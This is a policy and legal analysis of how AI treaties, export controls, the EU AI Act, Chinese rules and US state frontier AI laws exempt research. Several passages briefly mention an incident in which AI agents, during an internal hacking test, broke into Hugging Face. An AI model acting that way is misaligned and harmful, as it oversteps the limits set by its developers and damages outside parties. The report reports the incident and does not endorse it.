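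| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Most everyday uses of AI, and experiments that anyone may run in public | Limits on AI capabilities and on how fast algorithms improve |
| Center for AI Policy, model bill | Low-concern systems, and narrow tools after a short form | Permits for the systems of greatest concern |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that governments could combine to stop dangerous AI development. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty. The plan a government chooses determines which activities remain unrestricted. The emergency plan, for a world in which leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, would strictly limit training compute and ban research that makes algorithms more efficient. The researchers hope to exempt consumer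 computers, but not if dangerous models have already spread or people can train them with very little compute. Another plan would stop the production of new AI chips. It might not need any limits on research, because they think the chip ban alone could delay dangerous AI by decades.

The draft treaty is more exact about training runs. Those below 10²² operations need no approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must submit the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is a licence in the strict sense. The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as well as post-training that uses more than 10²³ operations on an existing model. A technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Evo 2's training run would exceed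 the 10²⁴ limit and need such an exception.

Small groups of chips, up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, could also stay unmonitored. At the speed assumed earlier in this report, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty has separate rules for research, which apply even to small training runs. They restrict work that would significantly improve general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that evade the monitoring. A new international office would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Scher and colleagues encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. But a better way to train a diagnostic model may work equally well for a general one. The treaty also gives no figure for how much research must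 cut compute to count as "dramatically" reducing it.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until about 2040. But its supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would make almost all AI research public. Anyone could buy compute in monitored data centres and run experiments with the same access as a researcher at a leading company. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that governments would watch the research and might agree to ban whatever worried them.

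Plan A sorts uses of AI into three tiers. AI that does AI research is an extreme risk and may run only inside the monitored research centres. AI used for dangerous subjects, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, is a high risk, and its operators must record what it does. Most other uses are in the lowest tier, which allows much more privacy.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024. The bill divides AI systems into four tiers by the security risk they might pose and requires permits for the most worrying. A fast-track exemption lets developers of narrow tools, such as self-driving cars or fraud detectors, fill in a short form instead of the full application. Because the bill regulates AI systems and the hardware behind them, researchers would be largely free to pursue new ideas with small models.

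Suppose a student using one chip discovers an optimiser that halves the compute needed to train large models. The student can publish it under both the model bill and Plan A, though under Plan A the two governments may then decide whether companies can use it. Under the draft treaty, the training run needs no approval, but the discovery is probably restricted research. The student would have to report it through a secure channel and might be forbidden to publish or teach it.

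Plan A and the draft treaty differ because they are meant to prevent different failures. The supplement to Plan A gives a very rough guess that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with 14 per cent under the tightest security. It accepts the extra leakage so that outside experts could find mistakes in companies' safety arguments, and companies would have less reason to race for algorithms that their rivals would see immediately. The case for openness is strong if poor regulation is the bigger danger, but openness does nothing to contain a discovery that makes dangerous AI cheap to build.

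Plan A's supporters recognise this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, warns that a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once "academic-grade hardware" is enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide the necessary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that if consumer hardware production were on course to roughly double, Plan A might call for limiting sales or redesigning the chips to prevent AI training. People could freely do small-scale research only while small-scale hardware remained harmless, so Plan A also limits how fast algorithms may improve.

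### Publishing research and the US Constitution

The US Constitution makes it much harder for the government to stop people from publishing research than to regulate the models they build. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government acts that prevent speech before it happens. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare licensing the release of AI models with classifying AI research as secret, both of which could lead to prior restraints. Scher is also an author of the draft treaty.

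Mark and Scher argue that a licence for releasing models would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if officials follow clear standards, decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and if a judge can review their decisions. If the safety tests depend on what a model writes, a court may also require the government to show that the rules are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think national security could meet this test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

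Stopping someone from publishing research is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people, a phrase from a concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. A paper about a more efficient optimiser would almost never meet this standard, because any harm would come later, through models that other people built. Other small experiments that are worrying because of indirect harm would be hard to censor for the same reason.

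The closest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The government controlled encryption software as a weapon and required an export licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on that speech. The rules gave officials too much discretion and did not guarantee applicants a prompt decision or review by a judge. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* binds no court today.

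Mark and Scher infer from the case that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which mainly instruct a machine. The government lost the case over its licensing scheme, and an AI licence with no deadlines and vague standards could fail for the same reasons.

Supporters of secrecy can point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they work privately and have never seen a government document. The government tested this power in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked the article, but a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the secrecy rule is constitutional.

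The precedent is weak for AI. The judge was dealing with a weapon whose destructive power nobody disputed, while Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown anything comparable. The Hugging Face incident would give the government more evidence, but a break-in at one company is far from irreparable damage to a nation, and it happened because a company ran agents, not because someone published a paper. Controlling nuclear weapons also depended less on secrecy than controlling AI would, since a bomb-maker needs uranium or plutonium as well as a design, while someone with a new training algorithm can rent the chips.

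The constitutional limit on censorship is a serious obstacle to the draft treaty in the United States. The treaty would forbid publishing, teaching or funding banned research, and Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with publication and funding. Funding is easier to restrict, because the government can decline to pay for research, as it now does for some pathogen work. That would affect universities much more than AI companies, which pay for their own experiments. Joining a treaty wouldn't remove the limit on censorship. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's lead opinion stated that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

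Congress would have to pass a law to impose either licensing or secrecy, because no agency has clear authority to do so now. It could probably require licenses for large training runs and for the release of dangerous models. But it would have to let researchers publish most small-scale work, even if legislators thought the resulting methods were too dangerous to exempt.

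## Exempting research by purpose in export control and AI law

The encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged were unusually strict. Since the 1980s, American export control has generally let researchers publish their results without a licence, even in sensitive fields. This exemption is needed because the controls cover information as well as goods. If a professor in Ohio explains to a foreign student how to make a controlled material, the law treats the conversation as an export to the student's home country, and the university may need a licence.

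This kind of exemption depends on why people do the work or what they plan to do with the results. A regulator can't measure purpose directly, so each law has to use some visible sign of it, and different laws use conflicting signs. Publishing a result frees it from American export control, but publishing an AI model can bring it under the EU's AI Act.

### The American promise to publish

President Reagan set the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning from American laboratories, and some had pressed scientists to hold back unclassified work. Reagan told agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it if national security required secrecy. They couldn't put other restrictions on unclassified, federally funded research unless a statute allowed it.

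The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

The Commerce Department's version, at 15 CFR 734.8, excludes technology or software from its export regulations if it comes from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. They must also be free to publish, meaning they haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Because the rule is an exclusion, nobody has to apply for it or notify the government. Until 2016 the regulation had separate provisions for universities, federal laboratories and companies. Now eligibility depends on whether the findings are meant to be published and free of such restrictions, regardless of the type of institution.

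A promise to publish is a sensible test for export control, which tries to keep information away from particular countries. Once a paper is on the internet, those countries can read it, so requiring a licence for the foreign student who helped write it would delay them by a few months at most. The promise is also fairly easy to check, because any restriction on publication would usually appear in the research contract.

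Suppose a manufacturer pays a university to develop a stronger carbon fibre. The best fibres are useful in both aircraft and uranium centrifuges, and export rules control the technology for making them. The work still qualifies for the research exemption if the contract lets the manufacturer briefly delay the paper to file a patent, or check that it doesn't reveal confidential data the manufacturer supplied. But if the manufacturer can veto publication, the results come under the export regulations, and sharing them with a foreign student may need a licence, depending on the technology and the student's country. The exemption applies again if the restriction ends.

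The exclusion covers the results of the research but generally not the information used to produce them. If the manufacturer shares an unpublished production method with the group, that method stays controlled even though the group will publish its own findings. The exclusion also doesn't cover equipment or samples. A similar AI law would exempt a university's findings about a company's unreleased model, but not the model's weights.

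The test works badly when publication itself is the danger, because it depends on whether information will spread and not on how much harm the information could do. The bird flu teams of 2011 would have met it by promising to publish every detail. An AI licence with the same exemption would favour a developer who posts a dangerous model's weights over one who keeps them secure. The short-lived AI Diffusion rule did this, because its limits on exporting weights didn't apply to weights that anyone could download. A safer exemption for AI could require researchers to publish their findings without requiring them to publish the model.

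### Britain's test of practical aims

In Britain, whether research is exempt from export controls depends on how close it is to a practical use. University of Liverpool's *Exemptions for the academic community* describes an exemption for basic scientific research, meaning experimental or theoretical work done solely to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts. Work towards a specific practical goal doesn't qualify. The exemption covers only dual-use software and technology, not physical goods or technology on the military list. It doesn't apply where there are concerns about the end use, such as a weapons programme.

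As a rough guide, the university tells its researchers that work at technology readiness levels of about 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify. The scale, which NASA developed, runs from 1 (basic principle observed) through 3 (experimental proof of concept) to 9 (technology proven in operation). Applied research and collaborations with companies usually fall outside the exemption.

The carbon fibre project would therefore get different treatment in the two countries. An American group that is free to publish could discuss its results with a co-author abroad straight away. A British group would probably need a licence, because a stronger fibre is a practical goal. Planning to publish wouldn't help, since Britain stops controlling information only once it is in the public domain. According to the University of Liverpool, even sending controlled technology overseas for peer review requires a licence.

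The British rule can thus cover sensitive information before it spreads, while a licence can still limit who receives it. The drawback is that somebody has to decide whether the work has a practical aim, and scientists often have several aims at once.

The EU and Britain both take the wording of their research exemptions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries. A Dutch case shows how hard that wording can be to apply. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his bird flu paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one, and his employer challenged the requirement. A district court ruled in 2013 that the work had a practical aim and so wasn't basic scientific research. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. Fouchier's team and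 the government could each fairly describe the same work differently, as basic research into how flu spreads or as making a virus that spreads.

Readiness levels would be a poor guide for AI. They measure how mature a technology is, so the optimiser experiments in the previous section would count as level 3 even though they could make every later model cheaper. AI methods can also move through the levels quickly. A new aircraft material may take a decade to get from proof of concept to use, but a company can put a training method that works on a small model into its next large run within weeks.

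### The AI Act's two exclusions

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems or general-purpose models, generally without requiring a licence. High-risk systems include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Two provisions exempt research from the Act altogether. The EU's July 2026 amendments left their wording unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

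| Provision | What it leaves out | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models that somebody both built and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, along with their output | Any other purpose |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development of any system or model before release or use | Release, use, or testing in real-world conditions |

Article 2(8) exempts the development of AI, including products the developers hope to sell, and Article 2(6) exempts scientists' use of finished AI made for science. An astronomer who develops a program to classify galaxies relies on Article 2(8) while writing it and on Article 2(6) when using it.

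Article 2(8) of the Act stops applying when a system or general-purpose model is placed on the market, or when a system is put into service. "Placing on the market" is the first time someone supplies a system or model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays. "Putting into service" is supplying a system for its first use, either to somebody else or for the provider's own use, for the purpose the provider intended. This second definition doesn't mention commercial activity.

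Recital 25, an explanatory passage that AI Act Explorer reproduces, links the two provisions. Product-oriented research is exempt until the resulting product is on the market or in service, when the Act applies to it. The recital adds that any other AI system which "may be used" for research remains subject to the Act. For example, the Act still covers a commercial chatbot when a scientist uses it to write up results. Recitals don't bind courts, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles.

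The words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) cause the most trouble. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) considers developers who start building a melanoma detector for hospitals, change their minds halfway, and finish it purely for research. Read literally, the exemption doesn't apply, because the developers once had another purpose. Meszaros and colleagues think this result would be illogical and call the case unclear. They are more certain that a commercial lung cancer system isn't exempt when a university buys it and uses it only for research, because the company built it to diagnose patients. The university may lose little by this, since the company has to make the product comply before selling it to anyone.

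Research that falls outside both exclusions may still face no duties. A program that classifies galaxies isn't high-risk, whatever its purpose. Pinsent Masons reports that EFPIA, a drug industry body, believes the high-risk rules wouldn't cover most AI in medicines research even if neither exclusion applied. So a researcher should first check whether the Act puts any duties on that kind of AI, and consider the exclusions only if it does.

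### A university that posts model weights

A university group trains a language model, studies it and posts the weights online with its paper. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts the training, and Article 2(6) exempts the group's own experiments if it built the model only for science. The dispute is over whether these exemptions also cover posting the weights.

In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that posting a model publicly can count as placing it on the market. The exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting AI into service but not placing it on the market, so they read it as "very narrow in scope", covering only use within an institution or by a direct research partner. Because anyone can download a public model for any purpose, it is also hard to maintain that its sole purpose is science. Yet the main machine learning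 conferences encourage authors to release models and code, and one of them, ICML, requires compliance with the AI Act in its ethics rules.

Under EU guidance on product law, whether a university is engaged in commercial activity is judged case by case, on factors including how regularly it supplies a product, what the product is like and what the university intends. A non-profit organisation can act commercially, but a charity or hobbyist who supplies something occasionally normally doesn't. A research group that posts one model with one paper therefore has a good case that its activity isn't commercial, while a laboratory that releases a new version every few months with a company partner has a weaker case.

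Wernick and Meding argue for a broader reading of "commercial" that includes professional activity. They reason that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and that many high-risk systems belong to public bodies, so a narrow reading would defeat its purpose. But the Act can apply to a police force or benefits office that builds its own system, because it covers putting a system into service, which doesn't require commercial activity. A narrow reading would therefore mainly exempt people who give models away, and most of the public sector would still be covered.

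Even if posting the weights brings the model under the Act, the duties may be light or absent. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 1-billion-parameter university model in the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of that threshold. Meta's small Llama took 7.2 × 10²³, which exceeds it.

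Most academic groups adapt someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for when this makes a group the provider of a new general-purpose model, although *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) complains that such thresholds remain undefined. A group becomes the provider if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the small Llama, that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹, one five-thousandth of the limit. For general-purpose models, an exemption based on the amount of compute therefore protects most university groups where the exemption based on purpose is doubtful.

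High-risk systems are a greater worry because their providers' duties don't depend on compute. Suppose the group adds a web page where visitors can upload CVs and have the model rank job applicants. The model and the page together form an AI system, and hiring is a high-risk use. The Act's separate exclusion for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. The provider must have risk management, technical documentation and more, which few doctoral students could put in place.

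Wernick and Meding suggest publishing only the weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems. The group could also state that it intends the model for scientific research alone, because the Act largely classifies a system by the purpose its provider gives it. However, a licence that permits only research doesn't count as open-source under the Commission's guidelines, so a group with a large general-purpose model would lose the lighter duties that apply to open-source models.

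Wernick and Meding think enforcers are unlikely to prioritise research organisations. By analogy with EU data protection law, they still consider it more likely than not that the Act will influence research. The analogy makes some effect plausible, particularly if university lawyers advise against releasing models, but it doesn't measure that effect.

### A hospital that tries a diagnostic system on patients

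A hospital develops a system to find lung cancer in scans. While the team trains and tests it on old scans in the laboratory, Article 2(8) exempts the work, even if the hospital hopes to sell the system. The team will then want to try it on current patients, but the exemption expressly doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Once doctors use its answers in routine care, the hospital has put it into service and the Act applies in full.

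To run such a test under the Act's general scheme for high-risk systems, the provider must submit a plan to a national authority, get the participants' informed consent and finish within six months, with one possible six-month extension. The authority must approve the test beforehand, so this part of the Act works as a licence, though a lenient one. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer.

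Medical AI systems normally follow a different route. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* summarises official guidance that a clinical investigation typically qualifies as real-world testing if it complies with EU medical device law. The hospital needs a sound study design, ethical review and informed consent, but does not have to meet all the AI Act's duties at that stage. This is sensible because hospitals have run clinical trials for decades and already have committees to review them. The 2026 amendments also extended the Act's testing framework from 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

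The Act is less clear about a system that runs silently, reading each new scan and sending its answer to the laboratory without any doctor seeing it. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing by the system's intended purpose and the system is making diagnoses. If the team is checking only the data connection, or whether the system copes with noisy input, the work may still count as development.

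The case for treating all silent tests as development is fairly strong. A hidden answer can't lead to the wrong treatment, and data protection law already covers the scans. Silent testing is also one of the safest ways to discover that a system fails on current patients before doctors rely on it, so burdensome rules could leave patients worse off. The law would have to make sure that the answers stay hidden, because a radiologist who glances at the system's list of urgent cases has begun to use it.

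Meszaros and colleagues also list ways a developer might dodge the testing rules. One could feed live patient data into a supposedly simulated environment. Another could split a diagnostic platform into three systems and submit only the image-processing part for approval, while the other two, diagnostic models in the laboratory, learn from the same patients. The researchers expect such schemes to fail, since the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU. But in their example of a Belgian company that hires an Indian firm to test its model on patients in India, nobody in the EU has to use the output, so the test may fall outside the Act and the patients would depend on Indian law. The company would still have to make the finished product comply before selling it in Europe.

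### A company that uses an unreleased model for AI research

Before releasing a powerful model, an AI company can use it internally to write code, run experiments and help design the next one. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act covers most such use but acknowledges that the question is open.

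Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can apply to a model used only inside the company that built it. Those duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and an unreleased model isn't on the market in the ordinary sense. But Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union", which appears to cover an internal research assistant. A model needs access to code, files and computers to do useful research, and giving it those tools turns it into a system, so almost any serious internal use would count.

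The same recital contains the best objection, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could describe its research as such a process. The regulator could answer that the research is essential if the company's next product depends on it. The regulator's reading seems better where AI does much of the development work, but it is weaker where the model only tidies up code.

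The company might also claim the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6), but Pistillo thinks this will rarely succeed. A general-purpose model that the company also plans to sell, or uses in its legal department, has more than one purpose. Even a model used only for research must be used for "scientific" research, which Recital 25 seems to distinguish from product-oriented research.

The AI Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. REACH describes scientific research and development as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific research. Developing a better reinforcement learning pipeline or a way to get more work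 out of the company's chips would be product-oriented.

The analogy with REACH is more helpful for judging a project's purpose than its scale. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. EU data protection law has a broad concept of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company's lawyers would cite that law instead of REACH.

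Article 2(8) won't exempt the assistant either, because the company has already put it into service. The article does exempt the development of the next model. The Act may therefore cover the assistant that does the research but not the model that the research produces, until the company uses or releases that model.

Geography limits the Act's reach. If the company is in California and only its staff there use the system, it is hard to call that use "in the Union". Pistillo argues that the Act would apply if the company shared the system's output with staff in Europe who then used it. A company could avoid this by keeping its European staff off the project. For the largest American developers, where the system and its output are used may matter more than the meaning of "scientific".

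The exclusion in Article 2(8) also leaves a gap for safety tests. A hacking test like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify if the company had neither released the model nor started using it internally, because it is testing that the company intends to keep in an isolated environment. The exclusion does not require the isolation to work, although laws against computer intrusion would still apply.

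### Whether the exclusions are too wide or too narrow

In *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), written before the Act was final, Colonna worried that companies could avoid the rules by labelling commercial work as research. Meszaros and colleagues share the worry, and add that some public funders require universities to work with companies, so even honest researchers may be unable to tell whether their work counts as research or commercial activity. Wernick and Meding fear instead that researchers who do nothing wrong will stop releasing models.

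The final wording makes arbitrage through Article 2(6) difficult for a large developer, because a model that many people can use for many things doesn't have a sole purpose. Article 2(8) offers more room because it sets no time limit on development, whereas a real-world test can last a year at most. A company that wants to delay its duties therefore has a reason to keep calling a working system a prototype.

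Finck doubts that Article 2(8) adds anything (*In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, 2025). The Act mostly applies to systems that are on the market or in service, so earlier work would largely fall outside it even without the article. Pistillo likewise finds the article consistent with the Act's general scope and not a true exception. Its most useful part may be the last sentence, which makes clear that testing a high-risk system on the public doesn't count as exempt development. For ordinary laboratory work, the article mostly offers reassurance, which a small university without a legal department may need.

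The EU could have cleared this up in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to make the Act simpler to apply, but it left both exclusions unchanged. The Commission has promised guidelines instead. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the Commission's plans, records that stakeholders had asked how to apply the exclusions to pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance on medicines would help the hospital, but it might do little for the university or the AI company unless it also explained when posting weights is commercial and when internal research is scientific.

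A definition could also come from data protection law. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes a separate Omnibus proposal that would define scientific research in the General Data Protection Regulation and could become a reference point for other EU laws. Wyber writes that no EU instrument now defines research in its operative provisions, but REACH does. The Commission's November 2025 draft allowed scientific research to serve a commercial interest as well. If courts applied that idea to the AI Act, more company research would count as scientific, and keeping product development out of the exemption would depend mostly on the words "sole purpose".

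### China's public-service test

China's rules on generative AI exempt research without defining science. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective that August. A draft from April had covered the research and development of generative AI as well as its use, but the final version applied to those who offer services to the public in mainland China. It expressly exempted companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

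This exclusion depends on whether a laboratory offers its system to the public. It applies whatever the laboratory's motive, however much compute it uses, and even if it keeps its results secret. Once the laboratory opens a chatbot to the public, it has duties concerning training data, content and users' personal information. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

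Under this test, the measures don't apply to a company that uses an unreleased model in its own research, a case the AI Act leaves less clear. They also wouldn't apply to a hospital that tries out a text-generating assistant among its own doctors, though medical law might. Posting a model's weights is harder to classify. The measures treat access to a model through an API as a service, but a file that people download and run themselves isn't obviously one.

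An audience test suits a government concerned mainly with what the public reads and sees, because a model without public users can't spread much content. It is a poor basis for exempting research from a frontier AI licence, because a model can be stolen or used in risky ways internally without having any public users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a rule that applies only once a model serves the public would not have required their developer to isolate them.

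## Exempting universities and smaller developers in US frontier AI law

An exemption can also depend on who does the work. Anyone can look up whether a college is accredited, and a company knows its own revenue, so nobody has to judge whether a project is really scientific. The frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois all put fewer duties on developers with less revenue, and New York also exempts its universities. None of the three requires a licence to train or release a model.

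### The three state laws

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes how New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match California's SB 53. Illinois then used both as models for SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

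| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | The same | The same |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempt if in New York, for academic research on AI models | No exemption in the definitions or main duties |
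| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Every frontier developer, however small, must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar details, which most developers already publish in a model card. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

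A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments and report regularly on the risks of using its models internally. Developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from these expensive duties but are still subject to other parts of the law.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence because the filing has to come first, but it is closer to a notification because the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe.

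California's legislature explained in the findings at the start of SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that such companies' models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces these findings.

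Revenue is a poor measure of which companies are small. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, so any company above the compute threshold has a lot of money, even if it has sold nothing yet. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no customers would still escape the heavier duties. New York's original law would have covered it, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. The amended law dropped this better test to match California's rule, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states.

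SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update its definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. The upper tier is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, so the department could reasonably recommend counting money raised or spent as well as revenue. The legislature would then have to change the law.

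### What New York's university exemption covers

New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York from the state's frontier AI law "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, regardless of purpose.

The words "in New York state" matter because the Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. If researchers at MIT trained a frontier model and posted its weights, and people in New York ran it, MIT could have duties under the Act that Columbia University wouldn't have for the same model. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 exempted accredited colleges wherever they were. Neither version exempts non-profit research institutes that aren't colleges.

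New York's "to the extent" wording is more lenient than the "sole purpose" test in the EU's AI Act. A European university can lose its exemption by having one other purpose, whereas a New York university that studies a model and also sells access to it would lose the exemption only for the selling. Research and sales may be hard to separate in practice. If someone stole the model's weights and people died as a result, the university would have to work out whether the theft fell under its research or its business before it knew whether to report it.

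The RAISE Act doesn't define academic research, so a university could call a project academic even if a company pays for it and can veto publication. The same project would fail the American export-control test for fundamental research.

### The reported condition on intellectual property

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Jones Walker, reported on 2 January that universities were exempt only if they didn't later transfer intellectual property rights to commercial entities. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such condition.

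The December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a related but different rule. If the original owner transferred the full rights to a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on the duties from then on. The rule applied to any seller, and the buyer didn't have to be a company. A university that sold a model kept its exemption for the research it had already done.

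Removing that rule may have left a gap. Suppose a New York university trains a model for research using more than 10²⁶ operations, then sells it outright to a company. Under the amended law, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The company has done neither, and the university was exempt when it trained the model. The state could argue that selling a model isn't academic research, so the university must report the release. Even if that is right, the duty would fall on the party that no longer controls the model. The deleted rule handled this case better, although a university could have avoided triggering it by keeping a small share of the rights.

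### What happened to the distillation clause

The December version also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if its training took far less than 10²⁶ operations. The March amendments removed this clause. Jones Walker's analysis, which described the law as the firm expected it to be amended, still included it.

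At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have applied down to about a thirtieth of the main threshold. It would still have missed many distilled models, such as the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example, which costs only about $170,000 to train. The cost of generating the student's training text wouldn't have been included, because the law counted only the cost of the final training run.

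Deleting the clause also made no difference to most universities and start-ups, because only large developers had duties, and a developer counted as large only if it had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would mainly have affected the smaller, cheaper models that large laboratories distil from their best ones. Under the amended law, a laboratory can release such a model without a transparency report if the model's own training stays below 10²⁶ operations, even though it may be nearly as capable as the original.

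### The universities' part in the campaign against the bill

Some universities belonged to a group that campaigned against the RAISE Act, though they may not have known about its advertising. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, reported that the group, the AI Alliance, includes New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern, as well as Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. In June 2025 the group wrote to New York lawmakers, calling the bill "unworkable". From 23 November it ran advertisements claiming that the Act would "stifle job growth". It probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on the advertisements, which may have reached more than two million people.

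Field asked several member universities whether they knew they were part of this campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had no comment by the time the article appeared.

The bill posed little threat to the universities, because the version the legislature passed in June 2025 already exempted academic research. The article gives no evidence that any of them asked for the advertisements. It's hard to tell how much the campaign achieved, because companies and a well-funded political committee opposed the bill too, and Hochul wanted to bring it into line with California's law. The $25,000 probably made little difference by comparison, though having respected universities as members may have helped the Alliance look like more than an industry lobby.

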